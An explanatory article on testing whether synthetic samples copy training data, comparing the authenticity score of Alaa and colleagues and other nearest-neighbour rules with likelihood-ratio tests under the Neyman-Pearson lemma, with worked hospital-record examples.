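# Testing whether synthetic samples are copies of training data: likelihood-ratio and nearest-neighbour tests

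## Generators, copied samples and hypothesis tests

A generative model, or generator, is a program that learns patterns from real examples and then produces new examples of the same kind, such as images, 3D shapes or rows of a medical table. Sometimes it outputs a copy of a real example, either exact or slightly changed. Researchers have devised several tests to detect these copies. The tests require a way to measure how close an output is to the real examples, and a theory of how to choose between two hypotheses when the evidence is noisy.

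Whether synthetic records copy real ones matters to hospitals because privacy rules keep most patient records inside the institution that collected them, and synthetic records seem to offer a way around this restriction. In Canada, a pilot project plans to link the McGill University Health Centre and the University Health Network through synthetic lung-cancer records, so that they can collaborate without exchanging real ones. Digital Health Discovery Platform's *Building a synthetic data network in Canada* describes such data as "non-reversible".

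Suppose a hospital trains a generator on the records of 10,000 lung-cancer patients and wants to publish the output. One synthetic record describes a woman of 61 with a stage III tumour who received two drugs in a particular order and survived 14 months. The training data includes a woman of 62 with the same stage, drug order and survival time. The synthetic record may describe a new patient who happens to resemble a real one, or it may be the real patient's record with her age changed by a year. The synthetic record alone isn't enough to tell which, since two real patients can also be that alike. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* reports that no robust and objective method exists for deciding whether a synthetic dataset differs enough from its source to count as anonymous.

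Some vocabulary makes the hospital's question more precise. The training set is the collection of real records that the generator learned from. Held-out data are real records from the same source that the generator never saw, which the hospital can obtain by setting some patients aside before training. They serve as a yardstick, because they show how closely a truly new patient tends to resemble the patients in the training set. To measure resemblance, most tests first turn each record or image into an embedding, a list of numbers in which distance is meant to track likeness. (Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that researchers often use for this, yields 2,048 numbers per image.) A sample's nearest neighbour is the training point at the smallest distance from it:

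$$d(x, T) = \min_{t \in T} \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t) \rVert$$

where $T$ is the training set and $\phi$ the embedding. A copy, or memorised sample, is a generated sample that reproduces one particular training point, exactly or with small changes. Any other generated sample is authentic.

### Copying, overfitting and membership

People use "memorisation" loosely for copying, overfitting and leaking who was in the training set. These can occur separately, and a test for one may provide no evidence about the others.

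Copying is a property of a single output, whereas overfitting is a property of the whole generator, whose outputs tend to lie closer to the training set than fresh real data would. An overfit generator need not produce copies. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) observed in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* that most overfit models never reproduce a training image, even in a trivially altered form. No distance measure will find a match for such models. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) examined 29 image generators and found that 24 copied essentially nothing, at most six samples in 500. Seven of those 24 had still overfitted, since their samples fell nearest to a training image, rather than to one of an equal number of held-out images, more often than chance would explain.

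Conversely, one copied patient record among ten thousand fresh ones would barely change any average taken over the whole output, so such an average is a poor measure of the risk to that patient.

Membership inference is the attempt to find out whether a real record was in the training set. For a lung-cancer dataset, the answer reveals a diagnosis, so it can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. A close copy of a distinctive record is strong evidence that the record was in the training set, but a synthetic dataset without copies may still reveal membership. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* warns that a generator that overfits, or that preserves rare patterns too closely, can leave a risk of membership inference.

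### Why quality scores miss copies

The hospital will probably have computed some measure of quality before it thinks about publication. For images the usual choice is the Fréchet distance, or FID when the embedding comes from an Inception network. It works in three steps. Embed the generated samples and a reference set of real ones; compute the average embedding of each set, $\mu_G$ and $\mu_R$, and its covariance matrix, $\Sigma_G$ and $\Sigma_R$, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together; then compare:

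$$\mathrm{FD} = \lVert \mu_R - \mu_G \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_R + \Sigma_G - 2(\Sigma_R \Sigma_G)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term measures the gap between the averages, and the second measures the mismatch in spread. Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means the averages and covariances agree exactly.

If a "generator" simply returns its training set, and that set is also the reference set, both terms are zero. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, compared this kind of generator with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by trying to fool a second network. Measured against the training images, the GAN scored 38.6 and the memorised training set 0.51. Using held-out images as the reference helps only a little, since the GAN still scored 38.6 and the memorised set 5.63. The memorised set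 still scores well because it is itself a sample of real data, so its average and covariance are close to those of any other large sample.

Gulrajani and colleagues give a general argument that other scores share the Fréchet distance's weakness. Suppose a score needs only $m$ samples to settle to within a small error $\varepsilon$, and a generator has memorised $m^2$ real points and draws from them at random. A batch of $m$ draws will more likely than not contain no repeats, and a batch without repeats looks just like $m$ fresh samples of real data. The score therefore cannot separate the memoriser from a perfect generator by more than $2\varepsilon$. To address this, they used a score that needs far more samples, training a new network to tell generated images from held-out ones. On that score the GAN did beat the memorised set, with 12.9 against 14.7 (lower is better).

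Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, distinguish copying from over-representation, in which a generator puts too many samples in some regions and too few in others. Scores like the Fréchet distance measure over-representation, so they can miss copying. For example, if the real data form two equal clusters, a generator that models one perfectly and ignores the other over-represents that cluster without copying anything. A generator that draws at random from its training set passes because it doesn't over-represent any region, even though every sample is a copy.

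In real training runs, a generator's score against the training set can improve while its outputs move closer to individual training samples. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (Pu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tracked a generator of 3D shapes during training. Its Fréchet distance to held-out shapes stopped improving at around 200,000 steps, but its distance to the training set kept falling while its outputs moved closer to individual training shapes. The training-set score alone would have suggested progress. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) treats FID as a secondary measure for the same reason.

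Competitors may copy the training data when a prize depends on such scores. In *On Training Sample Memorization*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2021) report on a contest to generate pictures of dogs from 20,579 training images, which drew 924 teams. They expected cheating, so they multiplied the FID by a penalty whenever a submission's images were, on average, too close to their nearest training images. They also read the code of the top 1,000 entries. Copying the training set was the most pronounced way of cheating. Some entrants submitted the training images unchanged, and others designed a GAN to memorise them.

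*Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge* (Jordon, Jarrett and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition to synthesise patient time series from Amsterdam intensive-care records. The judges ranked 16 submissions by how well predictive models performed after training on the synthetic data. The winner had added random noise to the real records, so a hospital using its method would have released slightly altered records of its own patients. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the entries and found that the winner did well on realism and variety but ranked among the worst for copying.

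A penalty like the one in the dog contest, or a better score like that of Gulrajani and colleagues, can lower the rating of a generator that copies much of its training data. But each gives only one number for the whole output, so the hospital can't use it to tell whether the record of the 61-year-old woman is a copy.

### Hypothesis tests

A hypothesis test is a rule for choosing between two explanations of where a record came from. One explanation is the null hypothesis, which we keep unless the evidence against it is strong enough, and the other is the alternative. The rule is fixed in advance and specifies the observations for which we reject the null.

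Such a rule can go wrong by rejecting a true null or by retaining a false one. The level of a test is the probability of rejecting the null when it is true, and its power is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, compared the two errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks, but the investigator has to decide how to balance them. They treated a test as a rule of behaviour that can keep the share of wrong decisions low over many cases, but cannot establish whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case.

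As an artificial example, suppose the hospital gives every synthetic record a closeness score, which is higher the closer the record is to its nearest neighbour in the training set. Suppose the hospital also knows that the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for authentic records and mean 2 for copies. The null hypothesis is that the record is authentic. If the hospital flags every score above 1.645, it will flag 5% of authentic records, so the level is 0.05. It will also flag about 64% of copies and miss the other 36%, so the power is about 0.64.

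The likelihood ratio measures how strongly one observation favours one hypothesis over the other: the probability (or density) of the observation under one, divided by its probability under the other. With the copy curve on top and the authentic curve below, the ratio for a score $x$ works out as

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = e^{2x - 2}$$

A score of 1 gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither hypothesis. A score at the cut-off of 1.645 is about 3.6 times as probable for a copy as for an authentic record, and a score of 3 is about 55 times as probable. Because the ratio always rises with $x$, flagging high scores is equivalent to flagging high ratios.

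### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The hospital could have used many other rules with a level of 0.05. Neyman and Pearson proved which of them is best when both hypotheses are simple, meaning that each completely specifies the probability distribution of the data. "A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1" is simple, but "a bell curve with mean 0" is composite because it doesn't specify the standard deviation.

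The lemma applies when the null density $p_0$ and the alternative density $p_1$ are both fully specified. If the ratio $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$ reaches a threshold $c$ with probability exactly $\alpha$ under the null, then the test that rejects the null when the ratio is at least $c$ is at least as powerful as any other test whose level is $\alpha$ or less.

The proof compares the ratio test with a rival test of the same level, setting aside the observations on which both reject. The remaining parts of the two rejection regions have equal probability under the null, because the levels are equal. Throughout the ratio test's part, $p_1$ is at least $c$ times $p_0$, while throughout the rival's it is less than $c$ times $p_0$. The ratio test's part therefore has at least as much probability under the alternative, so the ratio test has at least as much power. This also holds for a rival with a lower level,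 because its remaining part has less probability under the null than the ratio test's.

In the hospital's example, a two-sided test would flag scores above 1.96 or below −1.96. Its level is also 0.05, but its power is 0.52, compared with 0.64 for the one-sided test, because half of its false-positive probability comes from very low scores, where copies almost never fall.

Neyman and Pearson illustrate a subtler mistake with five measurements from a bell curve whose mean is known. The test must decide whether the standard deviation has a stated value or twice that value. The best test averages the squared deviations from the known mean. A tester might easily use the ordinary sample variance instead, which measures deviations from the average of the five measurements. At a level of 0.01, the best test fails to detect the doubled standard deviation 42% of the time, while a test based on the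 sample variance fails 49% of the time.

### Misses and false alarms

Nothing obliged the hospital to take "authentic" as its null. A cautious data officer might presume every record to be a copy and release it only if the evidence points strongly the other way. At the same level of 0.05, that officer rejects "copy" for scores below 0.355 and flags everything else. The curves, the score and the level are all unchanged, and yet the error rates trade places:

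| Null hypothesis | Flags scores | Authentic records flagged | Copies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is authentic | above 1.645 | 5% | 36% |
| The record is a copy | 0.355 and above | 36% | 5% |

If the hospital generated 10,000 records and all of them were authentic, the first rule would discard about 500 and the second about 3,600. Both rules have a "5% error rate", so the phrase is of little use unless the reader knows which error it refers to. The terms "type I error" and "type II error" are ambiguous in the same way, because they swap when the null and alternative hypotheses are swapped.

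It is safer to name the errors by what happens to the sample, because published tests differ on which hypothesis is the null. A miss is a copy that a test passes as authentic, and a false alarm is an authentic sample that a test flags as a copy. Alaa and colleagues take "copied" as the null. Their rule flags a sample that lies at least as close to its nearest training point as that point lies to any other training point. Meehan and colleagues, like Majhi and Bagchi, take as the null that the generator is not copying.

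## The authenticity test: from a mixture model to a nearest-neighbour rule

Alaa and colleagues begin with a simple model of a generator that sometimes copies. With probability $A$ it makes a new sample. Otherwise it picks a training point and adds a little random noise. The distribution of its output is then a mixture of two parts:

$$p_g = A\,p'_g + (1-A)\,\delta_{g,\epsilon}$$

Here $p'_g$ is the distribution of authentic samples and $\delta_{g,\epsilon}$ is the distribution of copies. The copy distribution puts some probability on each training point and blurs it with Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon^2$, which can be as small as we like. The probabilities are unknown and need not be equal, so the generator may copy one patient often and most others never. We want to estimate $A$, the long-run share of samples that are authentic.

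The mixture describes a neural network's output, not its workings, since the network doesn't actually choose between inventing and copying. The equation doesn't determine $A$ on its own. Even a perfect generator will sometimes produce a record very close to a training point, because new patients sometimes resemble old ones, and the equation doesn't specify whether such a record is invented or copied. The model also covers only one kind of copy, a training point with slight noise added in every direction. A mirrored photograph, or a patient record with one drug swapped for another, counts as a copy only if the embedding places it very close to the original.

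### Replacing the likelihood ratio with one bit

For a generated sample $x_j$, the null hypothesis is that it is a copy ($A_j = 0$) and the alternative is that it is authentic ($A_j = 1$). The mixture gives the likelihood ratio directly:

$$\Lambda(x_j) = \frac{p'_g(x_j)}{\delta_{g,\epsilon}(x_j)}$$

The authentic density is the numerator here, so a high ratio favours "authentic", the reverse of the ratio in the hospital's closeness-score example. If both densities were known, we could compute the ratio and choose a cut-off, but in practice both are unknown. A GAN provides samples but no density, and the copy density depends on how often the generator copies each training point and how much noise it adds.

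Alaa and colleagues therefore reduce each sample to a single yes-or-no observation. Let $i^*$ be the training point nearest to the sample, and $d_{g,j}$ the distance between them. The local spacing of that training point, $d_{r,i^*}$, is its distance to the nearest other training point. The observation is

$$a_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_{g,j} \le d_{r,i^*} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

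The authenticity rule flags the sample as a copy when $a_j = 1$. The local spacing shows how close two different real records come in that part of the data, so a generated record that comes even closer to a real one is suspect. Because this spacing is computed from the training set, the test needs no held-out data.

For $n$ training points and $m$ generated samples, the whole procedure is:

1. Embed the training points and the generated samples, if the raw data don't already have a sensible distance.
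2. For each training point, find the nearest other training point and record the distance. This is the local spacing.
3. For each generated sample, find the nearest training point and record the distance.
4. Flag the sample if its distance is no greater than the local spacing of that training point.
5. Divide the number of unflagged samples by $m$. The result is the authenticity score, or AuthPct.

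A program that compares every pair directly computes $n(n-1)/2$ distances in step 2 and $mn$ in step 3. If the hospital has 10,000 patients and generates 10,000 records, the total is about 150 million. Step 2 depends only on the training set, so the hospital can do it once and reuse the result for every generator it tries. The rule has no threshold to tune, and checking a single synthetic record takes only 19,999 distances: 10,000 to find the nearest patient and 9,999 to find that patient's local spacing.

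### A worked example

Suppose the hospital describes each patient by age in years and survival in months, and treats a year of age and a month of survival as equal distances. The training set has six patients:

| Patient | Age | Survival | Nearest other patient | Local spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 53 | 14 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 62 | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 62 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 70 | 22 | 4 | 10 |
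| 6 | 78 | 37 | 5 | 17 |

Patients 1 and 2, for instance, differ by three years and four months, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The generator produces three records:

| Record | Age | Survival | Nearest patient | Distance | Spacing of that patient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 61 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 2 | flagged |
| Y | 65 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 2 | authentic |
| Z | 78 | 28 | 6 | 9 | 17 | flagged |

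One record in three passes, so the authenticity score is 0.33.

Record X matches the 61-year-old woman whose record worried the hospital. The rule flags it because it lies closer to patient 3 than any other real patient does. The rule also flags record Z but passes record Y, even though Z is three times as far from its nearest patient as Y is. This is because Z's nearest patient, patient 6, has no close neighbours.

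The verdict on Z would change if the training set also included a 78-year-old who survived 33 months. That patient would be Z's nearest neighbour, at a distance of 5, and would have a local spacing of 4, its distance to patient 6. Z would then pass as authentic, even though a real patient would be closer to it than before.

### The gap in the derivation

To justify the rule, Alaa and colleagues work out the likelihood ratio of the bit $a_j$ instead of the full sample. Let $q$ be the probability that an authentic sample has $a_j = 1$. The possibilities are then:

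| Observation | Probability for a copy | Probability for an authentic sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_j = 1$ (flagged) | about 1 | $q$ | about $q$ |
| $a_j = 0$ (passed) | about 0 | $1-q$ | very large |

The mixture model gives the probabilities for a copy. If the noise is far smaller than the gap between training points, a copy's nearest training point is the one it came from, and the distance between them is less than the local spacing. The noise has to be small over all coordinates together. Noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ in each of $k$ coordinates moves a point by about $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$, which is about $45\epsilon$ for the 2,048 coordinates of an Inception embedding.

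How strongly a flag indicates copying depends on $q$. If $q$ is 0.01, a flag is 100 times as probable for a copy as for an authentic sample. If $q$ is 0.5, it is only twice as probable, which is weak evidence.

The published argument that $q$ is small takes one sentence. An authentic sample, Alaa and colleagues write, lies in the convex hull of the training data, and hence $P(a_j \mid A_j = 0)$ tends to zero and the ratio tends to infinity for a large training set. (The convex hull is the smallest region that contains every training point and has no dents or holes; in two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.) As printed, the formula concerns the wrong hypothesis. $A_j = 0$ means that the sample is a copy, and the sentence before has just put the same probability close to 1. The step needs

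$$P(a_j = 1 \mid A_j = 1) \to 0$$

It requires $q$ to approach zero. Authentic samples would then almost always have $a_j = 0$, for which the ratio is very large, and the rule would rarely make either kind of error.

The argument still fails with the corrected formula, because a sample in the convex hull can be closer to a training point than that point's local spacing. Suppose the training points are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 on a line. Every sample in the hull is at most 0.5 from its nearest training point, whose local spacing is 1, so the rule flags every sample and $q$ is 1. Enlarging the training set to a million evenly spaced points in the same interval shrinks both distances by the same factor, so $q$ is still 1.

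Real data are not evenly spaced, so this example doesn't give a realistic value for $q$, but it does show that being in the hull does not make $q$ small. Authentic samples also don't have to lie in the hull. In the hospital's example, the test passes record Y, which is outside the hull, and flags record X, which is inside it.

The derivation therefore shows that, within the mixture model, the rule almost never misses a copy whose noise is negligible, but it leaves the false-alarm rate $q$ unknown.

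This affects the authenticity score as well as individual verdicts. If the rule catches every copy, only authentic samples can pass, and a fraction $1-q$ of them do. The expected score is therefore

$$E[\hat{A}] = A(1-q)$$

The score estimates $A$ correctly only when $q$ is close to zero. Suppose a generator scores 0.4. If $q$ is zero, then $A$ is 0.4 and 60% of the generator's samples are copies. If $q$ is 0.5, then $A$ is 0.8 and only 20% are copies.

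### The original experiments

Alaa and colleagues use authenticity alongside two other measures. α-precision measures realism, as the share of generated samples that fall among the most typical fraction α of the real data. β-recall measures variety, as the share of real samples that the most typical fraction β of the generated data covers. They condense each measure into a single number between 0 and 1.

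Their main experiment draws on SIVEP-Gripe, a Brazilian database of 99,557 COVID-19 patients, although the appendix says the dataset they used had 6,882 records with 25 features each. They made synthetic versions with a plain GAN, a GAN variant called WGAN-GP, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and ADS-GAN. A VAE learns to compress records and reconstruct them, and ADS-GAN has an extra training penalty meant to keep patients from being identifiable. They then trained a model on each synthetic dataset to predict which patients would die, and tested each model on real patients. The ADS-GAN data gave the best predictions and the plain GAN's data the worst.

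The authenticity scores were 0.61 for the plain GAN, 0.59 for ADS-GAN, 0.51 for the VAE and 0.47 for WGAN-GP. The appendix adds a fifth generator, DPGAN, which had the lowest score, 0.38, even though it was trained with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the result. DPGAN could have copied training data most often, perhaps because its privacy setting was loose, but a large $q$ could also explain the low score.

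In ADS-GAN, λ sets the weight of the privacy penalty. Raising λ increased authenticity and lowered precision, and the authors propose that data holders use this curve to choose a compromise. At λ = 2 authenticity was 0.4, which they take to mean that "60% of patients may have personal information exposed". This doesn't follow, even if every flag is correct, because the score is a proportion of generated records, not of patients. In the worked example the rule flags two-thirds of the records, but their nearest neighbours are only two of the six patients. A generator could also produce thousands of copies of the same few people.

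The test can also serve as a filter, which the authors call auditing. They drew samples from ADS-GAN and discarded any that the authenticity rule flagged or that scored badly for precision. A mortality predictor trained on the remaining records did slightly better on real patients. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, rose from 0.76 to 0.78. Since the filter removed imprecise records as well as flagged ones, the gain may have little to do with copying, and the authors attribute it to the removal of noisy data points. Filtering also lowered the β-recall score from 0.29 to 0.20. The audited data have an authenticity score of 1.0 because the rule used to compute that score had already removed every record it flags.

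A high score can also mean that the samples are poor. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the VAE had the highest authenticity score, 0.82, while three GANs scored between 0.53 and 0.61. The VAE also made the least realistic digits. By a standard precision measure, only 22% fell within the range of the real data, compared with at least 89% for the GANs. Pure noise would score close to 1 because it is far from every training point. This is a good reason to report authenticity together with a measure of realism, as Alaa and colleagues do.

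The Hide-and-Seek contest offers a rare chance to check how often the rule misses copies, because the winning entry made each of its records by adding noise to a particular patient's data. Alaa and colleagues used a neural network to turn each time series into 280 numbers, then applied their rule. The winning entry's authenticity score was 0.36, meaning the rule still judged more than a third of its records to be authentic.

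On the COVID-19 data, the contest's "add noise" baseline scored 0.85 for authenticity, higher than many of the genuine generators. Its precision was close to zero, so the noise had apparently moved most records far from anything realistic. With enough noise, a record is no longer a copy in any useful sense, but the rule sets that threshold at the local spacing between training records, which has no particular connection to whether someone could still recognise the patient.

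### What other implementations compute

Published authenticity scores don't all use the same formula. The Python library seqme, which evaluates generated sequences, uses the original one. It compares each generated sample's distance to its nearest training point with the local spacing around that point, flags ties, and averages the results over the generated samples.

mlresearch, another Python library, differs only in how it treats ties. It flags a sample when the distance is strictly less than the local spacing, whereas the original rule also flags equal distances. This matters when the same record appears twice in the training set. The local spacing of that record is zero, and so is the distance to an exact copy of it, so mlresearch passes the copy as authentic.

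The code in pymdma's *Synthesis Validation* makes a larger change by flagging a sample that lies within the local spacing of any training point, not just the nearest one. In the worked example it would flag record Y, which is 9.4 from patient 5, whose local spacing is 10. The same library offers a realism score, improved precision, which counts a sample as realistic if it is no farther from some training point than that point's $k$-th nearest neighbour is. With $k = 1$ the two conditions are identical, so every sample that counts as realistic also counts as a copy, and the authenticity score is one minus the precision score.

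*HiFAKES* (Kamyshev, Moghimian Hoosh and Ouerdane, 2025) applies the measure to synthetic recordings of the current that household appliances draw. Its formula counts real points instead of generated ones. A real point counts if it is closer to another real point than to any generated sample, and the total is divided by the number of generated samples. In the worked example, patients 1, 2 and 4 meet the condition, and dividing three patients by three generated records gives a score of 1. The paper gives the range as 0 to 1, but the score can exceed 1 when there are more real points than generated samples.

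These differences are large enough to reverse the conclusion on the same six patients and three records:

| Formula | Authenticity score in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Alaa and colleagues; seqme; mlresearch | 33% |
| pymdma | 0% |
| Kamyshev and colleagues | 100% |

Kamyshev and colleagues report an authenticity of 93% for their generator and describe this as high realism. Under the original definition, a high score means that few samples are suspiciously close to training points, which is true of noise as well as realistic data.

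Going through the real points makes sense for counting the patients who have a synthetic record closer to them than any other real patient is. The hospital should then divide by the number of patients, which gives three out of six in the example. This better matches the claim about exposed patients that Alaa and colleagues wanted to make. However, the figure tends to rise with the number of records the hospital generates, because each new record may land near another patient, so a hospital could lower it by publishing fewer records.

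Some researchers use the same two distances without classifying individual samples. In *SDFlow*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) present a time-series generator and plot two distributions: the distances from generated series to their nearest real series, and the distances from real series to their nearest real neighbours. The two match closely, which they take as evidence that their generator doesn't copy. Such a plot would reveal large-scale copying, but a handful of copies would add only a tiny bump near zero.

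## What the Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees here

All published versions of the authenticity score compare distances from generated records with the spacing between training points. If a tester knew exactly how the generator makes its copies and its new samples, the Neyman-Pearson lemma would give the best test, which would instead compare those distances with the amount of noise in the copies.

### The test if everything were known

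Suppose the tester knows every part of the mixture model. Training point $t_i$ has a weight $w_i$, the share of all copies that come from it. The noise has standard deviation $\epsilon$ in each of $D$ coordinates, and authentic samples have density $p'$. The density of copies at a point $x$ is then

$$\delta(x) = \sum_i w_i\,(2\pi\epsilon^2)^{-D/2} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - t_i\rVert^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right)$$

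Each term falls off very quickly with distance. If a sample lies $2\epsilon$ from one training point and $10\epsilon$ from another of equal weight, the first term is $e^{48}$ times the second. Near a copy, one training point therefore accounts for almost the whole sum if the noise is small compared with the local spacing.

Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, worked out how small the noise has to be. The same sum, with equal weights, appears in the diffusion models they study, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They proved that when noise is added to a training point, that point contributes a large share of the sum, with high probability, whenever the noise is below the local spacing divided by a constant. For 1,000 training points, a share of 95% and a probability of 95%, their formula gives a constant of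 about 9.8, so noise below a tenth of the local spacing is small enough.

Keeping only the nearest training point, with weight $w$ and distance $d$, the log of the likelihood ratio is

$$\log \Lambda(x) = \log p'(x) - \log w + \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\epsilon^2) + \frac{d^2}{2\epsilon^2}$$

A high ratio still favours "authentic". Averaged over copies, the last term is $D/2$, and if the $n$ weights are equal, the three terms from the copy density then add up to the entropy (a measure of spread) of $n$ separate Gaussians. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the same expression, divided by $D$, to find when a diffusion model's output becomes tied to a single training point.

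The lemma's test passes a sample as authentic when $\Lambda$ is at least some threshold $c$. Solving for $d$ turns this into a cutoff on distance:

$$d_c^2 = 2\epsilon^2 \log\left(\frac{c\,w}{p'(x)\,(2\pi\epsilon^2)^{D/2}}\right)$$

The test flags any sample whose distance to its nearest training point is less than $d_c$. This cutoff is larger where authentic samples are rare and around training points that the generator copies often, but it depends on both frequencies only logarithmically, so they affect it much less than the noise does.

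If $p'$ is locally constant and the weights are equal, one cutoff serves for all the training points in a region. The squared distance from a copy to its source, divided by $\epsilon^2$, is a sum of $D$ squared standard normal variables, so it follows the chi-square distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. The miss rate is then

$$P\left(\chi^2_D > d_c^2/\epsilon^2\right)$$

A tester who wants to miss at most 1% of copies can read the cutoff from a chi-square table without knowing the density $p'$. The tester needs $p'$ only to find out how many authentic samples that cutoff will flag.

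### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each record consists of two numbers, in units such that a circle of radius 1 contains one training point on average. That is a density of $1/\pi$ training points per unit area. The points are scattered at random, authentic samples follow the same distribution, the generator copies all training points equally often, and $\epsilon = 0.05$. With $n$ training points, $w = 1/n$ and $p'/w = np' = 1/\pi$, so

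$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{\pi}\cdot 2\pi\epsilon^2 \cdot e^{d^2/2\epsilon^2} = 0.005\,e^{200d^2}$$

A sample exactly on top of a training point has a ratio of 1/200. The ratio rises with distance and reaches 1 at

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{200}} \approx 0.163$$

In two dimensions, the chance that a copy lands farther than $d$ from its source is $e^{-200d^2}$, which is 0.5% at this cutoff, so the test catches 99.5% of copies. It flags an authentic sample only if a training point lies within 0.163 of it. A circle of that radius contains $d^2 = 0.0265$ training points on average, so the chance that it contains at least one is $1 - e^{-0.0265}$, or 2.6%.

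Putting the cutoff at a ratio of 1 minimises the sum of the two error rates, but the hospital may not want to weight them equally. Fowlie (2021) points out in *Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* that a test that minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates is also the most powerful test at its own level, so the hospital can keep the same family of tests and move the threshold. If it considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag every sample whose ratio is below 10. The cutoff then moves out to 0.195, misses fall to 0.05%, and false alarms rise to 3.7%.

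The authenticity rule uses the local spacing as its cutoff, which averages 0.89 in this example. It misses about 0.4% of copies, slightly fewer than the test with the cutoff at 0.163, but it wrongly flags about 62% of authentic samples as copies. Since Alaa and colleagues take "copied" as the null hypothesis, their rule has a level of 0.4% and a power of 38%. The most powerful test at the same level has a power of 97%.

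The rule flags a sample that is 0.5 away from a training point whose local spacing is 0.89. But the likelihood ratio is $0.005\,e^{50}$, so the sample is more than $10^{19}$ times more probable if it is authentic than if it is a copy.

### How the cutoff depends on the noise

To see the general pattern, let $L$ be the side of a square (or a cube, in more dimensions) that contains one training point on average. With equal weights, the cutoff at a ratio of 1 is

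$$d_1 = \epsilon\,\sqrt{2D\,\log\frac{L}{\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

Apart from constants, this is the noise times the square root of the log of the spacing divided by the noise. When copies become tighter, the best cutoff shrinks almost as fast as the noise does. In the two-dimensional example:

| Noise $\epsilon$ | Best cutoff | Cutoff divided by noise | Copies missed | Authentic samples flagged |
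|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.280 | 2.8 | 2% | 7.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.163 | 3.3 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 4.1 | 0.02% | 0.17% |
| 0.001 | 0.0051 | 5.1 | 0.0002% | 0.003% |

In every row, the authenticity rule has an average cutoff of 0.89 and flags 62% of authentic samples. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, copies and authentic samples are almost perfectly separable, but the rule's cutoff is about 170 times too wide. The rule therefore loses the most information on near-exact copies, which should be the easiest to tell from authentic samples.

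The same problem arises with the hospital's six patients. Suppose its generator copies with a noise of 1 in both age and survival. Record X is 1 away from patient 3, and 61% of copies would land farther than that from their source. Record Z is 9 away from patient 6, and only about 3 copies in $10^{18}$ would land that far away. The rule flags both records, but the wide gap around patient 6 doesn't make the generator's copies noisier.

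Other researchers compare a sample's distance to its nearest training point with its distance to the second-nearest. Dodson and colleagues count a sample as memorised if the first distance is less than a third of the second. This rule counted 92.2% of the samples from a diffusion model trained on 1,000 small photographs as memorised, and none of the samples from one trained on 50,000. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) uses an adjustable threshold $c$ and requires the squared first distance to be at most $c$ times the squared second distance. The one-third rule corresponds to $c = 1/9$.

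These rules are stricter than the authenticity rule, but they still measure closeness relative to the spacing between training points. In the two-dimensional example with $\epsilon = 0.05$, the share of authentic samples that such a rule flags equals $c$, so the one-third rule flags 11% of them. It misses about 4% of copies. Lowering $c$ to 0.026 gives the same false-alarm rate as the best test, but the rule then misses 16% of copies, while that test misses 0.5%. The rule misses more because many training points have a neighbour so close that it doesn't flag their copies.

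Majhi and Bagchi use one fixed cutoff distance, a quarter of the median spacing between real images. In the example this is 0.21, close to the best cutoff, and it catches nearly every copy and flags 4.2% of authentic samples. Their test for a whole model, which counts only samples within this distance, flagged none of the 24 real generators that copied essentially nothing, including the seven that had overfitted.

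However, a cutoff of a quarter of the spacing works well only for some noise levels. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it would miss 11% of copies in the example, and with $\epsilon = 0.001$ it would flag about 1,600 times as many authentic samples as necessary. Majhi and Bagchi tried cutoffs from 0.15 to 0.5 of the median spacing on six borderline generators, and the verdict changed for three.

### What the lemma needs and the rule lacks

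The best test in the example depends on fully specified hypotheses, a statistic that preserves the likelihood ratio, and a threshold the tester can adjust, none of which the authenticity rule has.

The lemma applies only to simple hypotheses, which fully specify the density of the data. The mixture model leaves both densities unspecified because the weights, the noise and the authentic density are unknown, and some of these unknowns matter more than others.

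The weights are almost certainly unequal. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained diffusion models on subsets of a collection of small photographs and measured each training image's isolation by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied isolated images more often than images in crowded regions, though this difference weakened as the training set grew. A single model could produce both copies and new images.

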